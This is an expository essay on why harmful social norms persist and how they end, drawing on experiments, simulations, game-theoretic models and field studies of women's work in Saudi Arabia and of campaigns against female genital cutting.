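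People keep mistaking compliance for approval, even though each knows from his own case that someone can comply without approving. Bicchieri and Fukui (1999) explained that people can see others comply but can't see their reluctance, so they take the behavior as a sign of opinion. Each person then complies too, which adds to the evidence that misleads the next person, in a process economists call an informational cascade. A norm that rests on such a cascade can last a long time even though hardly anyone likes it, and can collapse quickly once people learn that others dislike it too.

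Suppose that 80 people in a village of 100 oppose a norm and 20 support it. An opponent loses 3 by following the norm. A villager who breaks it loses 0.1 for each person who disapproves of him. Every opponent believes that 70 of the others support the norm, so he expects to lose 7 by breaking it, which is more than he loses by following it, and he complies. The supporters comply because they believe in the norm. Everyone sees all 100 people following it, and nothing they see suggests that they have misjudged how many support it.

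| Situation of an opponent | Expected loss from breaking the norm | Cost of following it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks 70 others will disapprove | 7 | 3 | Follows |
| Thinks 40 others will disapprove | 4 | 3 | Follows |
| Knows that only 20 others will disapprove | 2 | 3 | Breaks |
| Knows that only 20 support it, but that all 99 others will show disapproval | 9.9 | 3 | Follows |

If the opponents learned the true number of supporters, each would stop following the norm, even if he expected everyone else to continue. In the village game with practices A and B, by contrast, nobody would have a reason to switch alone, even if everyone knew that everyone preferred B. Even a campaign that removed more than half of the opponents' error, by lowering their estimate from 70 to 40, would leave everyone complying.

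In the last row of the table, the norm's private opponents have begun to scold offenders. Their disapproval is insincere, but it hurts as much as sincere disapproval would. A survey revealing private opinion would therefore no longer free anyone to break the norm unless it also stopped the scolding.

Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2019), in *'Everybody's doing it'*, ran a laboratory experiment to test whether a bad norm needs pluralistic ignorance to persist. If the norm is simply an equilibrium of a coordination game, it should survive even when people know what others prefer. The results clearly favored the pluralistic ignorance explanation, in which uncertainty about others' preferences is crucial. Whether a bad norm lasted also depended on the strength of social interactions.

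This doesn't refute the coordination account in general. Once players learn that everyone prefers B, each can guess that the others are about to switch. A wrong guess usually has minor consequences in a laboratory, but a family that guesses wrong about a daughter's marriage may not get another chance.

### Why would an opponent punish anyone?

A person who dislikes a norm has an obvious reason to obey it if others punish disobedience. It is harder to see why he would punish people for doing what he would like to do himself. Centola and colleagues suggest that he wants to look sincere. Sincere supporters of a norm tend to despise people who follow it only to fit in, so someone who is pretending worries that the sincere supporters will notice. Criticizing an offender is an easy way to look like a believer. In witch hunts, for example, people who had confessed could prove their sincerity by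 naming others.

Centola and colleagues call this the emperor's dilemma, after Hans Christian Andersen's story in which a town admires the clothes of a naked emperor until a child laughs. They built a computer simulation to see whether a few believers could draw a skeptical population into enforcing a norm. Its 1,000 agents sit on a grid, each with eight neighbors. Believers always comply, but they press others to comply only when enough of their neighbors are breaking the norm. Skeptics start by breaking it, and each has a strength of conviction, S, between 0 and 0.38.

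A skeptic looks at the share of neighbors pressing for compliance minus the share pressing against it. If this net pressure is greater than S, the skeptic complies. If it is greater than S + 0.125, the skeptic also presses others to comply, which Centola and colleagues call false enforcement. Since 0.125 is one neighbor in eight, one more enforcer nearby can turn a reluctant complier into an enforcer.

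Suppose three believers sit side by side. A skeptic who borders all three feels a pressure of three eighths, or 0.375, if nobody presses the other way. That is enough to turn any skeptic whose S is below 0.25, about two thirds of them, into an enforcer. Each new enforcer adds to the pressure on the next ring of neighbors, so the norm spreads outward. In a typical run, everyone except the original believers was enforcing the norm by the 80th step. The believers had stopped because nobody around them was breaking it any more.

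The spread depended on what the agents could see. Five believers scattered among 995 skeptics had no effect, but a handful in a cluster could trigger a cascade through nearly the whole population. When every agent could observe every other, a small band of believers always failed, because the skeptics could tell how few of them there were. Ties to distant agents also hindered the spread. Cascades became rarer when the researchers rerouted more than about 1 percent of the ties at random, and stopped above 10 percent. An equal number of equally stubborn opponents could not prevent a cascade.

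In another version, skeptics who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it, and the norm collapsed. The new believers no longer needed to prove their sincerity by pressing others to comply, and they didn't believe strongly enough to enforce the norm for its own sake. By the end, two thirds of the population refused to comply. The result is a doubtful guide to real norms, because people who approve of a norm evidently don't always tolerate those who break it. In Senegambia, most cut women approved of cutting, and women there still mocked those who were uncut.

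Centola and colleagues presented the simulation as a thought experiment and knew of no evidence that clearly favored their mechanism over its rivals. In *Growing Unpopular Norms*, Merdes (2017) wrote that the field still lacked a formal model of pluralistic ignorance that researchers could meaningfully compare with the phenomenon's known properties.

### The wine and the nonsense essay

The simulation assumes that people who give in to pressure will put pressure on others. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested this with 52 students, who thought they were rating three wines along with five other tasters. All three wines came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to wine C. The other tasters were computer programs. Four gave their ratings before the student did, rating A highly and B even lower, on average, than C. The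 fifth rated A and B as equally good after the student had given a rating.

Twenty-seven students, about half, rated B below A. The students were then randomly assigned to grade one another's skill as tasters either in public or in private. Those who had gone along with the group gave the lone dissenter lower grades than the tasters who agreed with the group when grading in public, but preferred the dissenter when grading in private. Students who had not gone along preferred the dissenter in both cases.

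Some of the 27 may honestly have liked B less. Eleven students rated it above A although the group had panned it, so people can imagine a difference between identical wines. But that doesn't explain why the grades depended on whether others would see them, since the students rated the wines before they knew whether their grades would be public.

A second experiment used an essay instead of wine. The physicist Alan Sokal had written it as deliberate nonsense, but the researchers told students it was by a prize-winning Harvard philosopher. Students who graded it privately gave it 1.56 on average, on a scale where a D is 1 and an A is 4. Students who graded it publicly, after four others had praised it, gave it 2.73. As in the wine experiment, those who praised it marked the dissenter down in public. In private, they graded the dissenter about the same as everyone else.

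False enforcement also fooled observers. In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had publicly praised the same essay, and guessed what that person really thought of it. If the person had also given a critic of the essay a low grade for competence, the students guessed a private rating of 7.7 out of 10. If the person had graded the critic and a fellow admirer equally, the students guessed 6.3.

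Observers aren't always so trusting. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan cite various accounts of audiences that were quick to suspect enforcers of hiding something, and argue that suspicion depends on the context. The students in the wine and essay experiments also had nothing to lose by criticizing a stranger. Willer and colleagues expect less false enforcement when enforcers have something to lose, although they think criticism might be more convincing in that case. In their pilot study, students ignored the group when it claimed that the vinegar wine was better than B. People seem to need some doubt about their own judgment before they give in to mild pressure, and someone who hates a rule because it hurts has no such doubt. Enforcing a norm like that would take much stronger pressure than a bad grade from a stranger.

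### Saudi men and their wives' jobs

The best field evidence on mistaken beliefs comes from Saudi Arabia, where fewer than 15 percent of women had jobs in 2017 and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the others.

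Answering anonymously on their phones, 87 percent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 percent, and nearly three quarters of the men guessed too low.

The researchers showed the true figure for the session to a random half of the men. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and asked what their wives had done since.

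| Outcome | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in employment, but not the other differences. Correcting the men's beliefs therefore led more wives to look for work, but the study doesn't establish that more of them found it. The later outcomes also rely on the husbands' own reports.

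The information seemed to matter most to men who had guessed too low, as we would expect if beliefs were the obstacle. Their sign-up rate rose from 21 to 34 percent, while the rate among the other men hardly changed. But the difference between the two groups' responses could be due to chance.

To check whether the men had merely said what they thought a university wanted to hear, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey of about 1,500 men and, for half of them, hid the question in a list. Some men saw three statements about the labor market, and others saw the same three plus one about women's right to work. Each man reported only how many statements he agreed with, so nobody could tell what he thought of any one of them. The difference between the two groups' averages implied that 80 percent supported women's right to work, almost the same as the 82 percent who said so when asked directly.

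Bursztyn and colleagues also tried giving the information to women. A survey company offered about 300 female job seekers a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20 percent more pay. Of the women who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18 percent chose the mall job, compared with about 33 percent of those who learned that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home.

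The men's mistake seems to come partly from not talking about the subject. In a later survey, 59 percent of men said they rarely or very rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives. The average underestimate of support was 40 percentage points among men who discussed it very rarely and 4 points among those who discussed it very often. Talking may correct the mistake, but a man who thinks everyone disagrees with him may also avoid the subject.

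Mistaken beliefs were only part of what kept these women at home. Even among the men who saw the true figure, 68 percent took the gift card. Some of their wives already had work or didn't want it, but a man can also agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to take a job. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely repeated the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how a woman's job affects her family. Whether Saudi opinion counts as pluralistic ignorance may therefore depend on the question asked.

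The correction also faded, or the men never fully believed it. Months later, the men who had seen the figure guessed that 57 percent of their neighbors supported women's right to work, while the other men guessed 44 percent. The improvement lasted, but the 57 percent guess was still far below the 87 percent in the original sessions.

### What behavior and sanctions reveal

Suppose an anthropologist visits a village where everyone follows a rule and scolds the rare offender. She can infer that the villagers expect one another to comply, that they expect trouble if they don't, and that most of them prefer complying to facing that trouble. These inferences can help her predict what they will do or avoid giving offense herself.

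She can't infer that the villagers want the rule. They may all approve of it, they may be like the 80 opponents who think they are a minority, or they may know that nobody likes the rule and still fear the moralists. Seeing more scolding wouldn't help her decide, because insincere enforcers scold too, and the essay experiment suggests that she would take them for believers. Seeing no scolding wouldn't help either, since there is nobody to scold if the threat of punishment makes everyone comply. An AI system that learned norms only from sanctions would have the same difficulty.

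She could learn a little more from changes over time. In the simulation, as compliance rises, believers press others less and pretenders press them more. If the villagers scold hardest when almost everyone already complies, some of them may be pretenders trying to look sincere. But this pattern comes from the assumptions of one model, and there may be no change to study in a village that has followed the same rule for generations.

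Seeing what people do when they think nobody is watching would help her more. The students who had gone along with the group about the wine preferred the dissenter when they gave their grades in private. In a religious community that a psychologist studied in 1932, people publicly condemned gambling, smoking and drinking but did all three in private.

Anonymous questions also help reveal private views, as the hockey players' secret ballots did, though people may doubt that their answers are anonymous. In Saudi Arabia, direct and indirect questions gave nearly the same result, but among the Arsi Oromo, indirect questions found far more support for female genital cutting than direct ones did.

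## Do bad norms die out by themselves?

Footbinding and dueling ended only after mills, campaigns, laws or wars had changed the lives of the people who practiced them. Some social scientists think that bad norms tend to disappear even without such changes, because people copy what works and drop what doesn't. If that is right, a norm's survival for centuries is evidence that it works, and outsiders should be slow to call it bad.

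### The case for trusting old norms

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson made the best-known version of this argument in *Order Without Law* (1991). He studied how ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle. The county could change who was legally liable for the damage by declaring an area "closed range", but according to Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, Ellickson found that nobody paid attention to such changes. Neighbors followed their own rule that owners are responsible for what their animals do. In his review of the book, the economist Bryan Caplan explains that most people found it too much trouble to learn the law and go through formal procedures, so they fell back on common sense.

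Ellickson concluded that close-knit groups tend to develop efficient norms, meaning norms that make the group's members as well off as possible. A group is close-knit, in his sense, when power is widely shared and news of how people behave travels easily. Neighbors who will deal with one another for decades can return favors and gossip about cheats. Ellickson found similar order among nineteenth-century whalers, who often had to decide who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had killed. But their rules did not limit the catch, and the whalers went on depleting the stocks they all depended on.

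Competition between groups might also weed out bad norms. Punishment can hold almost any rule in place, so different groups may settle on very different rules. Boyd and Richerson argued that groups with useful rules would grow, conquer their neighbors or be imitated by them. This could rid people of a bad norm that none of them could change alone. But the process is slow. In 1995, Boyd, Richerson and Joseph Soltis estimated from records of warfare in New Guinea that a useful norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

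The anthropologist Joseph Henrich adds in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that customs may be useful for reasons that none of their followers can explain. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women spend days scraping, grating, washing and boiling bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who skipped the other steps would notice nothing wrong, though she might be slowly poisoning her family. Henrich thinks the useful steps accumulated over many generations as people copied households that did well, without anyone working out the procedure.

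### The critics

Eric Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, rejected Ellickson's thesis. He argued that even close-knit groups are likely to miss gains from acting together because of unequal information, strategic behavior and moral tradition. A fairly small number of politicians can change a statute, but changing a norm requires a great many people to change their more or less automatic reactions to what others do. Norms are therefore responsive to the people who live under them but hard for those people to revise.

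Posner also argued that a rule's survival in competition with other rules shows that it is efficient only if optimists can show that this kind of competition produces efficient results. Ellickson's ranchers and whalers are good examples, but they don't establish that it does so in general. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005) remark in *Norms in Law and Economics* that systematic empirical study of norms has been surprisingly difficult.

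Ellickson's conditions also exclude most of the norms that do serious harm. In a Chinese village, everyone could find out whose daughter had bound feet, but the five-year-old girls had no power. Footbinding is therefore not a counterexample to his thesis, but it shows that the thesis offers little reassurance about norms that harm people without a say.

In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton criticized his colleagues for assuming that a lasting custom must serve some purpose. He argued that people in small traditional societies often keep practices that damage their health and happiness. One of his cases was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders made no bone tools and ate no fish with scales, although their ancestors had done both. Some archaeologists doubt that these losses left the Tasmanians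 worse off. Henrich's explanation, which fits his own theory, is that a few thousand people were too few to keep difficult skills alive. But if he is right, the knowledge stored in a society's customs can also be lost.

Competition between groups has a mixed record of eliminating bad norms too. The Manchu, who did not bind their daughters' feet, conquered China, but their Chinese subjects continued the practice. Competition also favors whatever helps a group win, which may be a code under which young men must fight and die for the group.

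Manioc is a special case because nobody punishes a cook for leaving out a step. If her family falls ill, others can learn from her mistake. A family that left its daughter's feet unbound faced a penalty that came from the custom itself, so neighbors who saw its troubles would have learned only that breaking the custom was unwise.

### When the safer norm beats the better one

In separate 1993 papers in *Econometrica*, Peyton Young and the team of Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied which equilibrium a group ends up in if people occasionally make mistakes. Suppose two followers of a good norm get a payoff of 5 each when they meet, and two followers of a bad norm get 4 each. When followers of different norms meet, the one following the good norm gets 0 and the other gets 3.

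| | Other follows good norm | Other follows bad norm |
|---|---|---|
| Follows good norm | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Follows bad norm | 3, 0 | 4, 4 |

If a share q of people follow the bad norm, following the good one gives an average payoff of 5(1 − q), and following the bad one gives 4q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + q. The bad norm is the better choice whenever q is above one third, so its basin of attraction covers two thirds of the range, even though everyone would be better off under the good norm. Someone who has no idea what the other person will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2.5 from the good norm and 3.5 from the bad one. Game theorists call the bad norm risk-dominant because it is the safer choice under that kind of uncertainty.

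Now suppose ten villagers play this game. Each year, every villager makes the choice that would have been best given what the village did the year before, but has a 10 percent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If everyone follows the good norm, four mistakes in the same year are enough to tip the village into the bad one. The chance of at least four is about 1.3 percent a year, so the good norm lasts 78 years on average. Leaving the bad norm takes at least seven mistakes in the same year, which happens about once in 110,000 years. The village will switch back and forth forever, but it will spend more than 99.9 percent of its time following the bad norm.

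As mistakes become rarer, both waits grow, but the wait to leave the bad norm grows much faster. The share of time spent in the bad norm therefore approaches 100 percent, which makes it "stochastically stable". Kandori's team and Young used different models of how people learn, but both found that in games like this one, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, which is the safer choice when people are unsure what others will do, whether or not it is the better equilibrium.

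### How long is the long run?

In the marriage game, the safer norm is also the better one. With a marriage worth 10 and a harm of 2, the tipping point is 60 percent, so abstaining has the larger basin. The theory therefore predicts that a marriage pool will eventually abandon the practice and hardly ever return to it. The table shows how long that might take if families decided every year, again with a 10 percent chance of a mistake.

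| Change | Simultaneous mistakes needed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| First game, 10 people, good norm to bad | 4 | 78 years |
| First game, 10 people, bad norm to good | 7 | 110,000 years |
| Marriage game, 10 families, practicing to abstaining | 5 | 610 years |
| Marriage game, 100 families, practicing to abstaining | 41 | 2 quadrillion years |

The last figure is more than 100,000 times the age of the universe, so a pool of a hundred families could not rely on chance to move it to the better norm, even where chance favors that norm.

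Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait is much shorter if people deal only with their immediate neighbors. Suppose the families live in a ring and each considers only the two next door. A family with one neighbor of each kind expects 3 from practicing and 5 from abstaining. If two adjacent families stop by mistake, they will therefore keep abstaining, their neighbors will join them, and the change will spread around the ring. However, a bad norm spreads just as easily if it is the safer one. The result also matters less for marriage, because families usually look for spouses well beyond their immediate neighbors.

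Belloc and Bowles (2013) used a similar model in *The Persistence of Inferior Cultural-Institutional Conventions* to explain why arrangements can last even when almost everyone could do better. They had in mind pairs such as landlords and sharecroppers, or employers and workers. In their idealized Volkswagen, managers share control and workers cooperate, while in their idealized Fiat, managers give orders and workers resist. Both sides would prefer the Volkswagen arrangement, but Fiat's owners would do even worse if they shared control with hostile workers, and its workers would gain nothing by cooperating with managers who only gave orders.

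In this model, people are less likely to make a mistake when they would lose more by it. A person deviates with probability 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ is what they would lose by deviating and β measures how carefully people pursue their own advantage. If β is 1, someone who would lose 1 deviates 27 percent of the time. A family in the marriage game would lose 8 by stopping alone, so it would do so only about once in 3,000 times. The assumed 10 percent rate was therefore too high for a norm like footbinding.

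The wait for the better arrangement is shorter if its advantage is larger, and longer if people lose more by deviating or the group is larger. It is also longer if people are more rational, because they then rarely make the mistakes that could move them out of the bad norm. Belloc and Bowles conclude that no "invisible hand" picks out good conventions, at least not on a historical timescale. The wait is shorter where people act in groups. If all the workers in a firm change together, the wait depends on the number of firms rather than the number of workers.

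Elites can also keep a bad arrangement going if it gives them a larger share of a smaller total. They may resist a change that would benefit everyone because they fear that others will use the new situation to take more later. Belloc and Bowles treat this as a separate explanation, because in their model a bad convention lasts precisely when nobody is organized.

They admit that real change seldom comes from independent mistakes, since strikes and protests are deliberate and happen in clusters. So although the model shows that people can't rely on luck to end a bad norm, it is little help in estimating how long the norm will last once somebody sets out to end it.

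Bowles and Naidu (2008) write in *Persistent Institutions* that land tenure norms and inheritance customs can last for long periods and then change rapidly without any government policy. Ye and Zino describe a similar pattern in Spanish spelling. Writers switched from "solo" to "sólo" late in the nineteenth century, kept the accent for about a hundred years, and dropped it in the 2010s. The last change was not purely spontaneous, since the Royal Spanish Academy advised against the accent in 2010.

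### Infibulation after the slave trade

If norms disappeared when their original purpose did, we should find few that have outlasted the conditions that spread them. Infibulation may be one.

Mackie suggested that infibulation spread with the slave trade across the Red Sea. Traders on this route sold about two women for every man, and many of the women were sold as concubines in the Middle East. European travelers reported that infibulated girls fetched higher prices because buyers took the operation as proof of virginity. The practice is probably older than the trade, but free families in the regions that supplied the slaves may have come to see it as a mark of purity.

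In *Female Genital Cutting and the Slave Trade*, Corno, La Ferrara and Voena (2025) tested this idea with surveys of nearly 600,000 women from 28 African countries. They estimated how many people each ethnic group had lost to each of the four main slave routes between 1400 and 1900, relative to its land area. They compared women from different groups within the same country. Women whose ancestors had been more exposed to the Red Sea route were more likely to be infibulated, but exposure to the Atlantic, Saharan and Indian Ocean routes made no clear difference. This is good evidence against the idea that slave raiding in general brutalized societies and led them to harm their daughters.

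In *On the Economic Origins of Concerns over Women's Chastity*, Anke Becker (2024) instead traces infibulation to herding. Herdsmen had more reason to favor customs that restrained their wives, because they were often away for weeks or months and could not watch them. Becker combined surveys with an anthropological database of how ethnic groups lived before industrialization, and compared people within the same country. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each historical cause.

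| Historical cause | Outcome today | Change, in percentage points | Level for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea slave trade | Woman is infibulated | +5.7 | 8% |
| Red Sea slave trade | Woman has undergone any cutting | +2.5 | 56% |
| Red Sea slave trade | Woman wants cutting to continue | +2.6 | 37% |
| Herding | Woman is infibulated | +5 | 11% |
| Herding | Score for restrictions on leaving home | +3.2 | 35% |

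The comparison levels for the slave trade are averages among groups with no recorded exposure, and those for herding are averages for everyone surveyed.

Becker found no link between herding and milder forms of cutting, which do not make sex painful in the same way. She also did not find that women were more confined where men had traditionally farmed with plows. Plowing is also men's work, but it doesn't take them away from home. Both results support her view that the cause was men's absence rather than male dominance in general.

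The evidence for both accounts has weak points. Corno and colleagues had to infer the ethnic makeup of a slave trade in about 1.3 million people from records of 317 individuals, 204 of whom appear in the records of one Eritrean port. Groups near that port may look more exposed to the trade only because its records survived. To check that the trade was the cause, the researchers predicted each group's exposure from whether it had lived within 150 kilometers of a Red Sea slave port, and got a similar estimate. But they chose the 150-kilometer cutoff because it predicted slave exports best, and distance measured continuously did not predict them reliably. Becker made a similar check using how well the land suited herding, but in the analysis of infibulation, land suitability predicted herding too weakly for the check to add much.

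The two effects also can't simply be added together, because part of what each study attributes to its own cause may be due to the other. When Corno and colleagues included herding in their analysis of infibulation, the estimated effect of herding was close to zero. This doesn't refute Becker, since they used a cruder measure of herding and more countries than she did, but she did not account for the slave trade.

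The slave trade is the clearer example of a cause that has disappeared. All the women in that study were born after 1940, and nobody was preparing them for sale to a harem. Some women in Becker's sample may still have husbands who leave with the herds, although her estimate for infibulation hardly changed when she controlled for education, religion and living in a town.

Neither study shows what has kept infibulation going since the trade ended. Habit passed from parent to child is not enough, because Belloc and Bowles calculate that at plausible rates of such transmission, differences between populations would disappear within a few generations. Something must renew the practice in each generation, such as pressure from other women, a belief about purity or the demands of the marriage market. Any of these could have replaced the trade as the reason for the practice.

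### What persistence is evidence of

A norm's long survival can be evidence that it is the worse one, depending on the payoffs and how often people make mistakes. In the ten-person village where the bad norm is safer, the good norm has about a 2 percent chance of lasting three hundred years without a break, while the bad norm is almost certain to. If the village was equally likely to have started with either norm and has kept the same one for three hundred years, that norm is nearly fifty times as likely to be the bad one as the good one.

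In a marriage pool of ten families, the same record would be weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because universal practice has about a 61 percent chance of lasting three hundred years, while universal abstention is almost certain to last that long. With a hundred families, both would almost certainly last, so the visitor would learn nothing from the record.

A norm's long history is therefore evidence that abandoning it alone is risky. It is better evidence that the norm is useful when people could have tried an alternative at little risk and kept it if it worked. Shasta County's ranchers could do that with their rule about stray cattle, but a Somali mother who wonders whether her daughter could marry without being infibulated can find out only by risking her daughter's chance of marrying.

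## What has worked to end harmful norms?

A large group can't count on chance to end a harmful norm, so somebody has to set out to end it. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from campaigns against female genital cutting, which have tried joint pledges, classes, films, milder rituals and laws.

### The villages that stopped together

In 1996, 39 women in Malicounda, a Senegalese village of about 3,000 people, were taking a course run by the nonprofit Tostan on literacy, hygiene, women's health and managing village projects. When the teacher brought up female genital cutting, the women refused to take part and switched to Bambara, which was not her people's language. Several days later they began comparing experiences and found that injuries each had thought unusual were common. The village imam told them that Islam did not require cutting and that he had never had his own daughters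 cut.

The women won over the rest of the village, and on July 31, 1997, Malicounda publicly declared that it would stop. People in nearby Keur Simbara decided they could not stop without consulting relatives in ten other villages. Two men spent eight weeks going from village to village, and in February 1998 representatives of 13 villages, with a total of 8,000 people, made a joint declaration.

Mackie had recommended such pledges in 1996, modeled on those of the Chinese societies against footbinding, but the Senegalese villagers had never heard of his article. He took their success, and especially Keur Simbara's insistence on including the families it married into, as support for his theory. Others suggested that the Bambara, a local minority, simply wanted to resemble the Wolof majority, who do not practice cutting. Mackie replied that 18 Fulani villages made a similar declaration in June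 1998 in Kolda, a region with few Wolof.

But a village can declare that it has stopped cutting and then carry on. *The effectiveness of a community-based education program on abandoning female genital mutilation/cutting* (Diop and Askew, 2009) tested whether cutting declined by comparing villages that had Tostan's classes with similar villages that did not. The table shows Ball's summary of the results for women.

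| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of cutting, program participants | 72% | 16% |
| Approve of cutting, comparison villages | 89% | 60% |
| Daughters aged 5–10 uncut, program participants | 21% | 49% |
| Daughters aged 5–10 uncut, comparison villages | No change | No change |

Approval fell by 56 points among participants and by 29 points without the program, perhaps partly because Senegal had banned cutting in 1999, so the classes account for at most 27 points of the decline. The result for daughters is more impressive. Diop and Askew also found less cutting among the daughters of women who lived in the program villages but had not attended the classes, which suggests that the change spread.

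The comparison has several weaknesses. The two groups of women differed from the start, and women who sign up for such a course may be more willing to change than their neighbors. Mothers reported whether their daughters had been cut, and some may have hidden it because cutting was a crime and they had spent months in lessons on its harm. Some of the uncut girls may have been cut later. The groups in Mali also differed from the start. *A realist synthesis of controlled studies to determine the effectiveness of interventions* reports that 8 percent of the program group and 25 percent of the comparison group opposed cutting before the program began.

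A pledge also needs support after it is made. Diop, Moreau and Benga (2008), in *Evaluation of the long-term impact of the TOSTAN programme*, recommended more help for villages that had made a declaration and for families that had given up cutting. *What interventions are effective to prevent or respond to female genital mutilation?*, a review of evidence from 2008 to 2020, rated declarations highly effective when organizers followed up on them. It also found that paying traditional cutters to take up other work largely failed, as we would expect if parents still wanted the service. In Senegal, village chiefs can fine families who join a pledge and then break it, according to *Geographic Variation of Female Genital Mutilation and Legal Enforcement in Sub-Saharan Africa*. Such fines may deter families who would otherwise gain by breaking a pledge in secret.

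### Declaring in public or counting in secret

Tostan combines months of teaching with a declaration, so its record can't show how much the declaration adds. A trial in Somalia, where 98 percent of women have undergone cutting, gives a better idea. In *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*, Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues tried to reduce infibulation, which Somalis call Pharaonic circumcision. They did not target the milder form, called Sunna, because a pilot study had found that most people really did support it.

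The researchers held meetings in 141 communities, with more than 8,000 men and women. Everyone voted in secret on whether to abolish infibulation and then guessed the result, with a reward for accuracy. Some meetings ended there. In others, the organizers announced the result, asked everyone who favored abolition to step into a circle drawn on the ground, or did both.

On average, people had overestimated their neighbors' support for infibulation. Announcing the vote reduced the chance that a daughter underwent infibulation over the next two years by 39 percent, while the circle made no difference on average. *Changing Harmful Norms* (La Ferrara, 2025) groups the meetings by how much support for abolition people had expected before the vote. The table shows the share of daughters who underwent infibulation.

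| After the secret vote | Meetings that expected more support | Meetings that expected less support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Organizers announced the result | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Supporters stepped into the circle | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Both | 3.3% | 4.1% |

The circle seems to have worked only among people who expected others to support abolition. Where people expected little support, fewer stepped forward, and the half-empty circle gave onlookers reason to think that support was indeed low. The circle was also a poor guide to private opinion. In 81 percent of communities, at least as many people stepped into it as had voted for abolition, so some of them may have stepped in without privately supporting it.

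This is evidence against the idea that a public declaration can start a change by itself. It is weaker evidence against Tostan's approach, because villages in its program made their declarations only after long discussion, when people probably already expected their neighbors to join in.

The announcement had a large relative effect but a small absolute one, because infibulation had already become rare. When the researchers counted parents' plans as well as completed cuts, the fall in infibulation could have been due to chance. The share of daughters who were uncut and whose parents planned to keep them uncut rose from 3.6 percent to 6.8 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance. Nearly nine in ten girls had still undergone Sunna or were going to.

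An Ethiopian trial by Gichohi and colleagues, published in December 2025, suggests that how people hear about their neighbors' views matters. Interviewers told parents individually how many people in a nearby community opposed female genital cutting. The parents' beliefs about their own community did not change. Fathers became 8 percentage points less likely to plan to have a daughter cut, though this result held up only partly after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Mothers' plans did not change.

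The Somalis had learned about their own community together, so each of them knew that the others knew. An Ethiopian mother who heard a figure about another village from a stranger had no reason to think that her neighbors had heard it too. The Ethiopian parents also had a smaller mistake to correct, since before the trial they guessed on average that 53 percent of local women supported cutting, when about 42 percent did.

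### How large must a minority be?

In the 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of about 25 percent could get a group to adopt a new name for a face. In other laboratory experiments, groups have kept a norm after it became bad for most of their members. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, had participants choose between two options and penalized them for failing to match others. The payoffs gradually changed so that more and more people would have been better off if everyone switched. A model of tipping points correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would give up its old norm.

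A simplified model shows why groups get stuck. Suppose the new norm is worth d more to each person than the old one, and a person loses k by failing to match someone else. If a share p of the others have switched, staying with the old norm gives an average of −kp and switching gives d − k(1 − p). Switching is better once p passes a tipping point of 1/2 − d/(2k). When d is 2 and k is 4, the tipping point is 25 percent of the group. When k is 10, it is 40 percent. If d then grows to 8, the tipping point falls to 10 percent, but a group in which nobody has switched still keeps the old norm, because nobody gains by switching alone unless d exceeds k.

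In Centola's experiment, the new name was no better than the old one, but the computer players kept using it no matter how often they failed to match. Andreoni's groups had no such players, so someone had to accept losses to go first. Those who did tended to be more tolerant of risk and more averse to conformity than the others.

Andreoni and colleagues also let some groups choose the penalty for not matching, and those groups set it too high and kept the harmful norm. Most groups changed when the experimenters helped them reach a common understanding of what they would gain. Knowing only that 25 percent was once enough is of very little use to a campaigner, because the share needed depends on what people lose by going first and whether anyone is willing to lose it.

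Outside the laboratory, the Tipping Point Initiative tried to reduce child marriage in rural Bangladesh by working with girls, parents and community leaders at the same time. *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that a randomized trial in 51 communities found no significant effect on average.

### Whom to persuade first

Campaigns usually begin with the people most ready to change, since they are the easiest to persuade and the most likely to come to a meeting. In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (2020), Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and Ernst Fehr, three of the researchers behind the henna study in Sudan, argued that this can be a mistake. They modeled what happens when everyone is influenced by others but some people need much more encouragement to change.

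In a hypothetical village, all 100 families practice female genital cutting. Thirty are eager to stop and will do so once 10 families have stopped. The other 70 are reluctant and will wait until 40 have stopped. A campaign can persuade some families to stop whatever the rest do.

| Families the campaign persuades | Total after eager families respond | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 eager | 30 | 30 |
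| 30 at random (9 eager, 21 reluctant) | 51 | 100 |
| 10 reluctant | 40 | 100 |

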